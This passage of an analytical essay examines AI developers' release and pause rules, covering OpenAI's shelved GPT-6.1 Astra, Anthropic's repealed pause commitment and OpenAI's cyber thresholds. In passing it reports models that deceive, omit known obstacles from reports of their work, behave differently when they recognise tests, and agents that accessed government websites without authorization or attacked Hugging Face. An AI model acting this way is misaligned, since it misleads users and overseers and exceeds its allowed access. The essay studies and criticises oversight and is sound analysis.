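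Some of the evidence fits a fixed criterion. Jain spoke of a "bar", and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model did badly on tests of following instructions. It also showed more deception than its predecessor, which OpenAI had described as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. A rule against releasing any model that is worse than its predecessor on scope or honesty would have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra.

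But Jain cited no such rule and gave no scores, and a committee judging case by case could also say that a model "didn't quite meet the bar". In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, said the model had failed OpenAI's "safety threshold" and compared releasing it to selling a car with unreliable brakes. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted a way to determine how the company had reached it. He was right to ask, because OpenAI had not published a threshold that anyone could compare with the model's results.

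Judgment, probably informed by test scores, seems the more likely explanation. Either way, because some of GPT-6.1 Astra's metrics looked bad, the decision did not test the most demanding part of OpenAI's 2025 promise, which was to block a model on qualitative signals even when its metrics looked good. A closer test would be another model like HH, with good scores, happy users and a few testers who could not quite say what was wrong.

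### The pressures that week

OpenAI had commercial reasons to launch. It had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Its annual developer conference was the day after the announcement, and Rai notes that OpenAI had unveiled products there before.

There were also strong reasons to wait. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the day of the conference. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. Florida's attorney general was asking a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Altman had also publicly supported a slowdown. Releasing an agent that OpenAI knew was worse at respecting limits would then have given its critics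 a very good example.

None of this proves that OpenAI acted to protect its image. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that a different model caused the incident behind the training pause, so OpenAI wasn't simply withdrawing the model responsible. The reported test results were also a sufficient reason to wait. But because waiting served both safety and public relations, the case shows little about what OpenAI would do with a similar model when it was getting less public attention.

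Waiting also cost OpenAI less because it had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and in October the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI says Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, the unit of text it charges for. OpenAI also says Terra is more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and be honest about obstacles. The training pause was also short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1.

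### Seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before the stock market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until the next year. Commercial pressure was at least as visible in November as in September, and the industry's safety record was still under scrutiny.

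The new model had a weakness close to one of the reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, an agent might tell a user that it has updated a set of accounts without mentioning that one file would not open.

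A strict rule against getting worse on any measure of honesty would therefore have blocked GPT-6.2 Astra. Either OpenAI had no such rule in November or it didn't apply it to this result. It may instead have had a fixed minimum standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed and GPT-6.2 Astra met, or have judged the decline too small to justify another delay. Either would be defensible. OpenAI did act on another regression before launch, adjusting the model's refusals after finding that users could get around its restrictions more easily. It also disclosed the reporting problem, as it had promised in 2025 to do with known limitations.

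thezvi gives two reasons for concern even about the results that stayed level. As models become more capable, the same score may conceal more risk. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was under test. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, it can pass a fixed limit without any engineer having gamed the result. Judgment based on those tests has the same weakness, although a committee can also consider how the model has behaved in daily work inside the company.

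OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the shelved model's results beside those of the models released before and after it. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had omitted known obstacles in 6% of its reports, the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 20% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 8%. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November would then look reasonable, because the reporting problem had largely been corrected. If GPT-6.1 Astra's figure had been 9%, OpenAI would find it much harder to explain why it rejected that model for how it reported its work and then released the next one.

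## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise was stricter than OpenAI's and came earlier. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. The company keeps every version of the policy online with a log of changes, so outsiders can see how the commitment changed from adoption to repeal. The man who led the repeal has also described working under the rule.

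### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) modeled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a degree of danger with the safeguards it required. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed. It would also reach ASL-3 if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own.

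Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. Before deploying one, it had to have world-class experts try, and fail, to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe. If the company could build models faster than it could put these measures in place, it would "pause the scaling" or delay deployment. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

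Under its policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the danger level. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore reach at most four-sixths of the danger level by the next, which left some room for slow tests. But nobody knew how to measure the sixfold margin. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and it removed the number from the policy.

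In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic also ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It would substantially loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such frameworks, described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that the company was acting unilaterally. But Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, even if the trust disagreed.

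### How the escape clause widened

METR, which had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, proposed an escape clause for them in 2023. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contained a looser one in a footnote.

| Text | When the developer could relax its safeguards | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks, and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them | Tell its employees, board and government that its own scaling was no longer safe |
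| Version 1.0, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments and, where possible, make its case publicly |
| Version 2.0, 2024 | Another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |

Version 2.0 covered ordinary competitors, which version 1.0 would not have done. Anthropic also now argued that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic would add little to the danger, which is close to the excuse it had ruled out a year earlier. Outsiders would have had trouble checking the new condition, since few people can tell what a rival is about to build.

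Version 2.0 made one part of the rule stricter. Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below each capability threshold, and if it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. NASA had done the opposite before the *Challenger* launch, when engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was not ready.

Most of the other changes gave Anthropic more discretion. The company replaced fixed tests with a general argument about what a model could do. Self-replication, which had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, now prompted further testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. The maximum interval between rounds of testing rose from three months to six, after Anthropic had completed one round three days late. The company said the delay had allowed better tests and posed minimal risk, which is plausible for such a short delay. It concluded from this and a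 few other lapses that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another 2023 promise, which was to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It said that capabilities don't come in neat levels. The new version of its policy added two higher thresholds that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, but left most of the detail of those safeguards for later. Anthropic therefore approached its first ASL-3 launch without having worked out the higher standard it was committed to meeting eventually.

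### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping an amateur make a biological weapon was low. Under version 2.0, that was enough to trigger the safeguards, even though Anthropic had not shown that the model could provide such help.

Here the rule settled a doubtful case in favor of caution at the launch of a flagship product, as its defenders hope a rule will. A committee judging case by case might have launched with the old safeguards, since the evidence of danger was weak. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The safeguards may have been an expensive precaution against a danger that didn't exist yet, and anyone who adopts a rule has to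 accept that kind of error.

The most visible safeguards were classifiers, separate models that detect and block weapons-related questions and answers. They are meant to withstand jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy.

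He attributes some of this to research and much of it to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that sold access to the models had to run the same protections. These people had different managers and different views of what was dangerous, and many were busy with other work. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, had grounds to involve himself in all of this work.

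A report on the safeguards, written for the board and the public, also gave staff a useful argument against weakening them. When somebody proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update.

Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy, and Karnofsky had helped design policies of this kind. Anthropic (2026) notes that other developers have also built classifiers against biological weapons, so some of the work might have happened anyway, though Anthropic may have influenced those developers. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. But his account is specific, and it supports Kaplow's point that engineers who know a requirement in advance can build to meet it.

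He is less positive about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He worries that the company may have neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many more kinds of attack. People working to a written requirement can overlook what it leaves out, even when nobody is trying to game it.

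### A footnote amended before the launch

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. Version 2.0 had listed the company's own employees among the people who must not be able to steal the weights, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The standard therefore no longer covered an expert engineer who wanted to steal a model for money.

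Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The biological threat at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risk. For automated AI research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which had little to do with theft.

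These arguments are sensible and may be right, but Anthropic cited no new evidence for them. It could have made them when it wrote version 2.0 seven months earlier, but instead made them when the standard was about to apply. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant protecting the weights even from sophisticated technical employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they turned out to have. If he is right, the amendment ruled out an interpretation that Anthropic would have had trouble satisfying.

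Anthropic redefined the standard openly and under the policy's own procedure. The policy also allowed it to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and tell its board and the trust about them, or to delay the model. If every loosening had needed six months to take effect, Anthropic would have had to choose one of those options or argue that it already met the old standard. The waiting period might not have made anyone safer, if disloyal engineers really were a small part of the danger, but it would have prevented a company with a finished product from deciding how much security the product required.

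### Ruling out an AI research threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained two thresholds for models that can do AI research. The first, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The second, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. It required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect against theft by states.

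In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company relied on a judgment that the model could not yet replace a junior colleague, and its account of the decision gives no score that settled the matter. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

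Anthropic had to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it, and that burden of proof should have mattered here. In 2025, growing doubt about biological weapons led the company to activate stricter safeguards, but in 2026 it responded to growing doubt about AI research by concluding that Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold. That difference is defensible if the evidence about Opus 4.6 was stronger, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it was. Tax practitioners read the evidence generously even when they had to meet a numerical threshold, and Anthropic's threshold for AI research had no number.

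Anthropic still did some further work after the finding. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model that followed, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The report covered some of the same ground as an affirmative case. Since ASL-3 security was already in place, declaring that the model had crossed AI R&D-4 would probably have added only a modest immediate burden. The next threshold was much more demanding.

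### "An enormous amount of pressure"

Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable probability of crossing AI R&D-5, or a similar threshold for state weapons programs, within about two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

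Preparation for ASL-3 had been urgent and focused. For ASL-4, he felt the company could either spend heavily on projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope it wouldn't need to meet the requirements soon. Everyone knew that declaring a threshold crossed could be extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision, but he wanted that pressure removed.

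Karnofsky's admission is the most direct testimony available about how commercial pressure affects a release rule. He advised the officer who had to make these findings, and the admission is awkward for his employer. It confirms what skeptics of rules predict: when a strict consequence depends on an open question, people come under pressure to answer the question in a way that avoids the consequence.

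Karnofsky's account should be treated with caution. He had been pushing for the revision since February 2025, led the drafting and takes significant responsibility for the result, so the pressure he describes is also part of his case for repealing the rule. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a stake in the company's success. His remark concerns the two higher thresholds, so it isn't evidence that anyone distorted the finding on Opus 4.6. He believes no call was unreasonable, but a sincere person would say so whether or not the pressure had affected him, since people rarely notice their own motivated reasoning.

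Karnofsky concluded that the consequence was too severe, but his testimony could also support the conclusion that Anthropic should not have been deciding whether its own models had crossed the threshold. An outside assessor who lost nothing by declaring a threshold crossed would have felt much less of this pressure.

### Version 3.0 and its reasons

Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, two weeks after its statement on Opus 4.6. It turned the safeguards it had required of itself for the most dangerous models into recommendations for the whole industry, but kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a commitment. Anthropic cited three difficulties as reasons for the change.

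The first difficulty was that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. This ambiguity is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but a weaker reason for the company to drop its own rule, because version 2.0 had handled unclear cases by assuming the model was dangerous, and that approach had worked in 2025.

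In a political climate that favored growth over regulation, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. The argument depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front, which Anthropic has a strong incentive to hold. One critic replied that a developer is no longer cautious if it moves as fast as an incautious one.

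Finally, some safeguards looked unachievable for a company acting alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". That example makes the old policy look somewhat more demanding than it was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, equates the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had warned that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4, so SL5 was relevant but not the minimum.

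Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have betrayed the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for repealing the commitment openly, since a quiet redefinition would have been harder to notice.

Two kinds of document replaced the pause commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what follows. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve, which is a real check much like the two-agency consent in American bank supervision.

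Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the danger is contained, in which case Anthropic must match them. Both conditions require knowledge of rivals' unreleased work, which Karnofsky says is very hard to get. He expects this part of the policy to do little good or harm.

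### Whether it ever bound anyone

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. He had been complaining that Anthropic was advancing the state of the art after seeming to promise that it wouldn't. They answered that the policy, unlike any vague earlier assurance, was an explicit commitment he could hold the company to. Habryka thinks a company that can rewrite a promise whenever its leaders disagree with it has not promised anything, and that Anthropic should have described the policy as a statement of current intentions.

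Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. But he points out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the escape clause was public. He had never aimed for one company to pause alone, and he expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. Other critics answered that people had expected the safeguards to change, not the pause commitment to be removed, and that some had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples.

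He also denies that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, because changing it took him a year of effort. This is his best evidence that the commitment had some force. During that year, Anthropic launched Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under the old rule, even though a senior adviser on the policy wanted the implied pause removed. But the delay doesn't show that the rule would have stopped a launch. Anthropic repealed the pause before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, partly because its leaders expected to face that choice.

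The rule seems to have bound the staff more than the leaders. Engineers and product managers who would have preferred to work on something else built classifiers because the policy required it. When a requirement threatened to seriously harm the whole company, its leaders changed it. This fits the remark Elster quotes, that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mainly because everyone knew that leadership had publicly set a goal, and not because of the threat of a pause. If he is right, a roadmap of ambitious but achievable goals could work as well as the pause commitment, or better, since people may do better when a goal is within reach. The events of 2025 can't settle this, because the public goal and the threatened pause were both in force. A fairer test will come when a roadmap goal conflicts with a launch date.

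Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. Their main worry was that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny, and keeping it would have signaled that the danger was serious. A report that finds the risk too high but justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the repeal but not the new reports. These concerns matter more where laws require developers to publish frameworks like this one.

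Williams and Freund came to see version 3.0 more favorably mainly because they thought the roadmap and the Risk Reports made Anthropic more transparent and helped to compensate for the lost pause. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but they thought this unlikely. It could also have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, but they thought it would then have been tempted to claim that its own models added little risk. They preferred that it admit its limits. Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but version 3.0 doesn't remove the temptation, because Anthropic can still defend a release by arguing that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's, and it still has reason to exaggerate.

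Anthropic could also have taken a middle course, keeping the old rule until it needed the escape clause and introducing the roadmap in the meantime. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong. He rejected it because staff would have had two conflicting plans to follow, and because he expected nobody outside the company to be alarmed when it invoked the clause. He also thought the old rule would have continued to distort risk assessments, a drawback that critics of the repeal have to accept. The advantage of keeping the rule is that Anthropic would have had to identify a particular model and a particular danger when it gave up the promise.

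He is probably right that Risk Reports will be more honest now that a bad finding no longer triggers dire consequences. An assessor finds it easier to write "high risk" when the launch will go ahead anyway. But the finding protects people only if someone acts on it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. It must obtain outside review only when a report covers a model of extreme capability and leaves out important information. They suggest it could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board's approval for its most capable models.

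### After the repeal

Anthropic amended the new policy three times in its first three months, and not always in its own favor. In April the company gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer, which moved some control away from the people who launch models. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat.

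An earlier amendment, also in April, clarified the AI research threshold. Some readers had thought the threshold covered a model that doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, which a model would probably reach later because research also depends on computing power. The company didn't consider this a significant change to the policy. In the same update, it reported that it had met two of its roadmap goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects. Launching projects doesn't guarantee results, so Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

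The April text also made explicit that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if no rule required it to. According to Dario Amodei, the company has used that freedom by holding back Mythos, one of its most capable models, for four months.

The four-month delay is among the best evidence for case-by-case judgment in Anthropic's record. It was long for an industry where developers release new models every few weeks. Because no binding rule forced it, it may be better evidence of the company's willingness to wait than a compulsory pause would have been. But the account comes from the chief executive, who benefits from a reputation for restraint, and thezvi has said that the company doesn't always show restraint. One delay also doesn't show what the company would have done if a rival had released an equally capable model in the second month. Even when version 3.0 obliges Anthropic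 to wait because it is in the lead, the obligation ends once the company no longer believes that its lead is significant.

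## OpenAI's risk thresholds and the laws that now back such rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has the kind of rule that Anthropic repealed. It blocks releases and also requires OpenAI to stop developing a model at the highest level of danger. In 2026, OpenAI's models reached the framework's two cybersecurity thresholds within seven months. Outsiders also began to gain legal power over such rules that year.

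### High and Critical

The April 2025 version of the framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability thresholds.

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. In cybersecurity, a model can qualify by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. For example, it might find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance.

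| Level | During development | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| High | Security controls, such as strict limits on access to the model | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level, which it must then apply | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The halt is the strictest provision in the framework, but OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself and had not written one as of April 2025. A company with a finished model can therefore write a standard that the model already meets. This isn't necessarily a loophole, since a halt needs some condition for ending it.

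### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was closer to a fixed rule. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every area with the safeguards in place, and it couldn't further develop a model that still scored critical.

In 2025 OpenAI called this rescoring "flawed" and dropped it. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions about weapons, and engineers train it to refuse until it answers only 5%. A jailbreak may still bring back most of the answers. Under the old rule, staff could therefore game the score without intending to. The new text requires them to identify how a safeguard could fail and test it against those failures.

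That is a better question, but it can't be answered with a number. A commentary published that month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but complained that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both points seem right. The new test measures the right thing, which the old one didn't, but it is less precise.

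The company also removed persuasion from the risk areas that can block a launch. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm, one of which is that the damage is immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow shift in public opinion would rarely qualify. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, partly because people outside classified programs can't study them fully.

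OpenAI redefined its risk categories when it dropped persuasion, and it did so openly and gave reasons. Nine days later, it began rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o. The old category would probably not have caught that model, because its fault was agreeing with people rather than changing their minds.

The 2025 text also introduced the escape clause about competitors' releases, which OpenAI can't use without announcing it. Competitors can also influence a decision less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival has already released a poorly protected model, the group could conclude that OpenAI's model adds little danger and that its existing safeguards are enough. The text doesn't clearly require OpenAI to announce that conclusion.

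### GPT-5.3-Codex is treated as High

In late 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. On February 5, 2026, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. This was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and described the decision as a precaution.

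The rating changed the terms of the launch. OpenAI's list of protections, quoted in Fortune (2026), included automated monitoring and "trusted access", which limited advanced capabilities to approved users. But there is no sign that the rating delayed the launch. OpenAI had expected to need these safeguards and had time to prepare them, as Kaplow's theory predicts. As a result, most of the burden of complying with the rule had passed by launch day.

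### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its High cyber rating required. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

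OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

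The disputed wording is in a table. One column lists what OpenAI must do about a High cyber model, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the neighboring column, which describes the danger that a model with both abilities could get around OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitoring.

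OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards. If they exist to stop a model that can act alone for long periods, a model that can't do so doesn't need them. The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one of the text, because OpenAI left the condition out of the column of requirements. Even on that reading, a public launch wouldn't by itself breach the requirement, which concerns large-scale use inside the company. To establish a breach, somebody would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and with what protections.

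OpenAI could also have complied another way. An appendix to the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment, so OpenAI could have argued that the model met the requirement because it lacked autonomy. Instead, it used the same claim to argue that the requirement didn't apply. If the requirement had applied, OpenAI would have had to document its evidence in a safeguards report, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to find that evidence sufficient. That might have been difficult, since Nolan notes that OpenAI admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

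OpenAI was unsure about both the model's cyber skill and its autonomy at launch, but only the doubt about cyber skill led to stricter treatment. Anthropic handled uncertainty in a similarly uneven way across its thresholds for biological weapons and AI research.

Nobody with authority has publicly settled this dispute over interpretation. If the Midas Project is right, it was a case of reclassification. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a developer could similarly follow the stricter of two plausible readings of a safety rule until it amends the text. Under that rule, OpenAI could have clarified the sentence before the launch, as the Midas Project said it should have, but not in the launch documents.

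### What the release rule didn't reach

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to an unreleased model, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. But the attack closely resembled the danger that the disputed sentence described.

The attack also showed that OpenAI had weaker protections in some of its own tests than on the products it had released. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It later said that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the attack. A rule that blocks a release can't prevent harm that a model does before anyone proposes to release it.

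### Astra reaches Critical

On August 7, OpenAI published the first warning about the model that became GPT-6 Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The previous night, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

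On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and much other work on Astra was waiting for safer facilities. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took.

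By September 1 the company had rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. The model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and the rollout began two days later.

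| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High | Launched with extra safeguards and no known delay |
| August 7 | Astra might be Critical | Parts of its development paused |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical, but its safeguards were sufficient | Cleared for release after delays |
| September 3 | No new finding | Rollout began without general access to the strongest cyber functions |

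To release Astra, OpenAI accepted restrictions that made it a worse product for some paying customers. Only a small group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity, with a wider program for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

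The rule only partly explains the delay. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI would have been under pressure to tighten its security even if Astra had been a weaker model. But the cyber rating had a separate effect, because OpenAI reserved its strictest controls for Astra and other cyber-related work.

### Whether OpenAI should have halted

Taken literally, the Critical rule required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified the safeguards for that level. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. On August 28, four days before it declared Astra Critical, it restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of the model.

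OpenAI can argue that the halt never applied, because it had specified and built the safeguards before it made the finding. The argument's weakness is the period after August 7. In February, when OpenAI couldn't establish that a model was High, it treated the model as High anyway. In August, when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it imposed its strictest security but not the halt. The framework ties the halt to a model reaching the threshold, which gives OpenAI a textual defense but also a reason to take its time over the finding.

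The company had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it announced that it would revise the text, much of which dated from 2023, according to Axios. Two weeks later it rated and cleared Astra under the existing version. It appears not to have published a new version by mid-November, though it described parts of its new standard in a post on August 18 and more in the September 1 post that announced Astra was ready.

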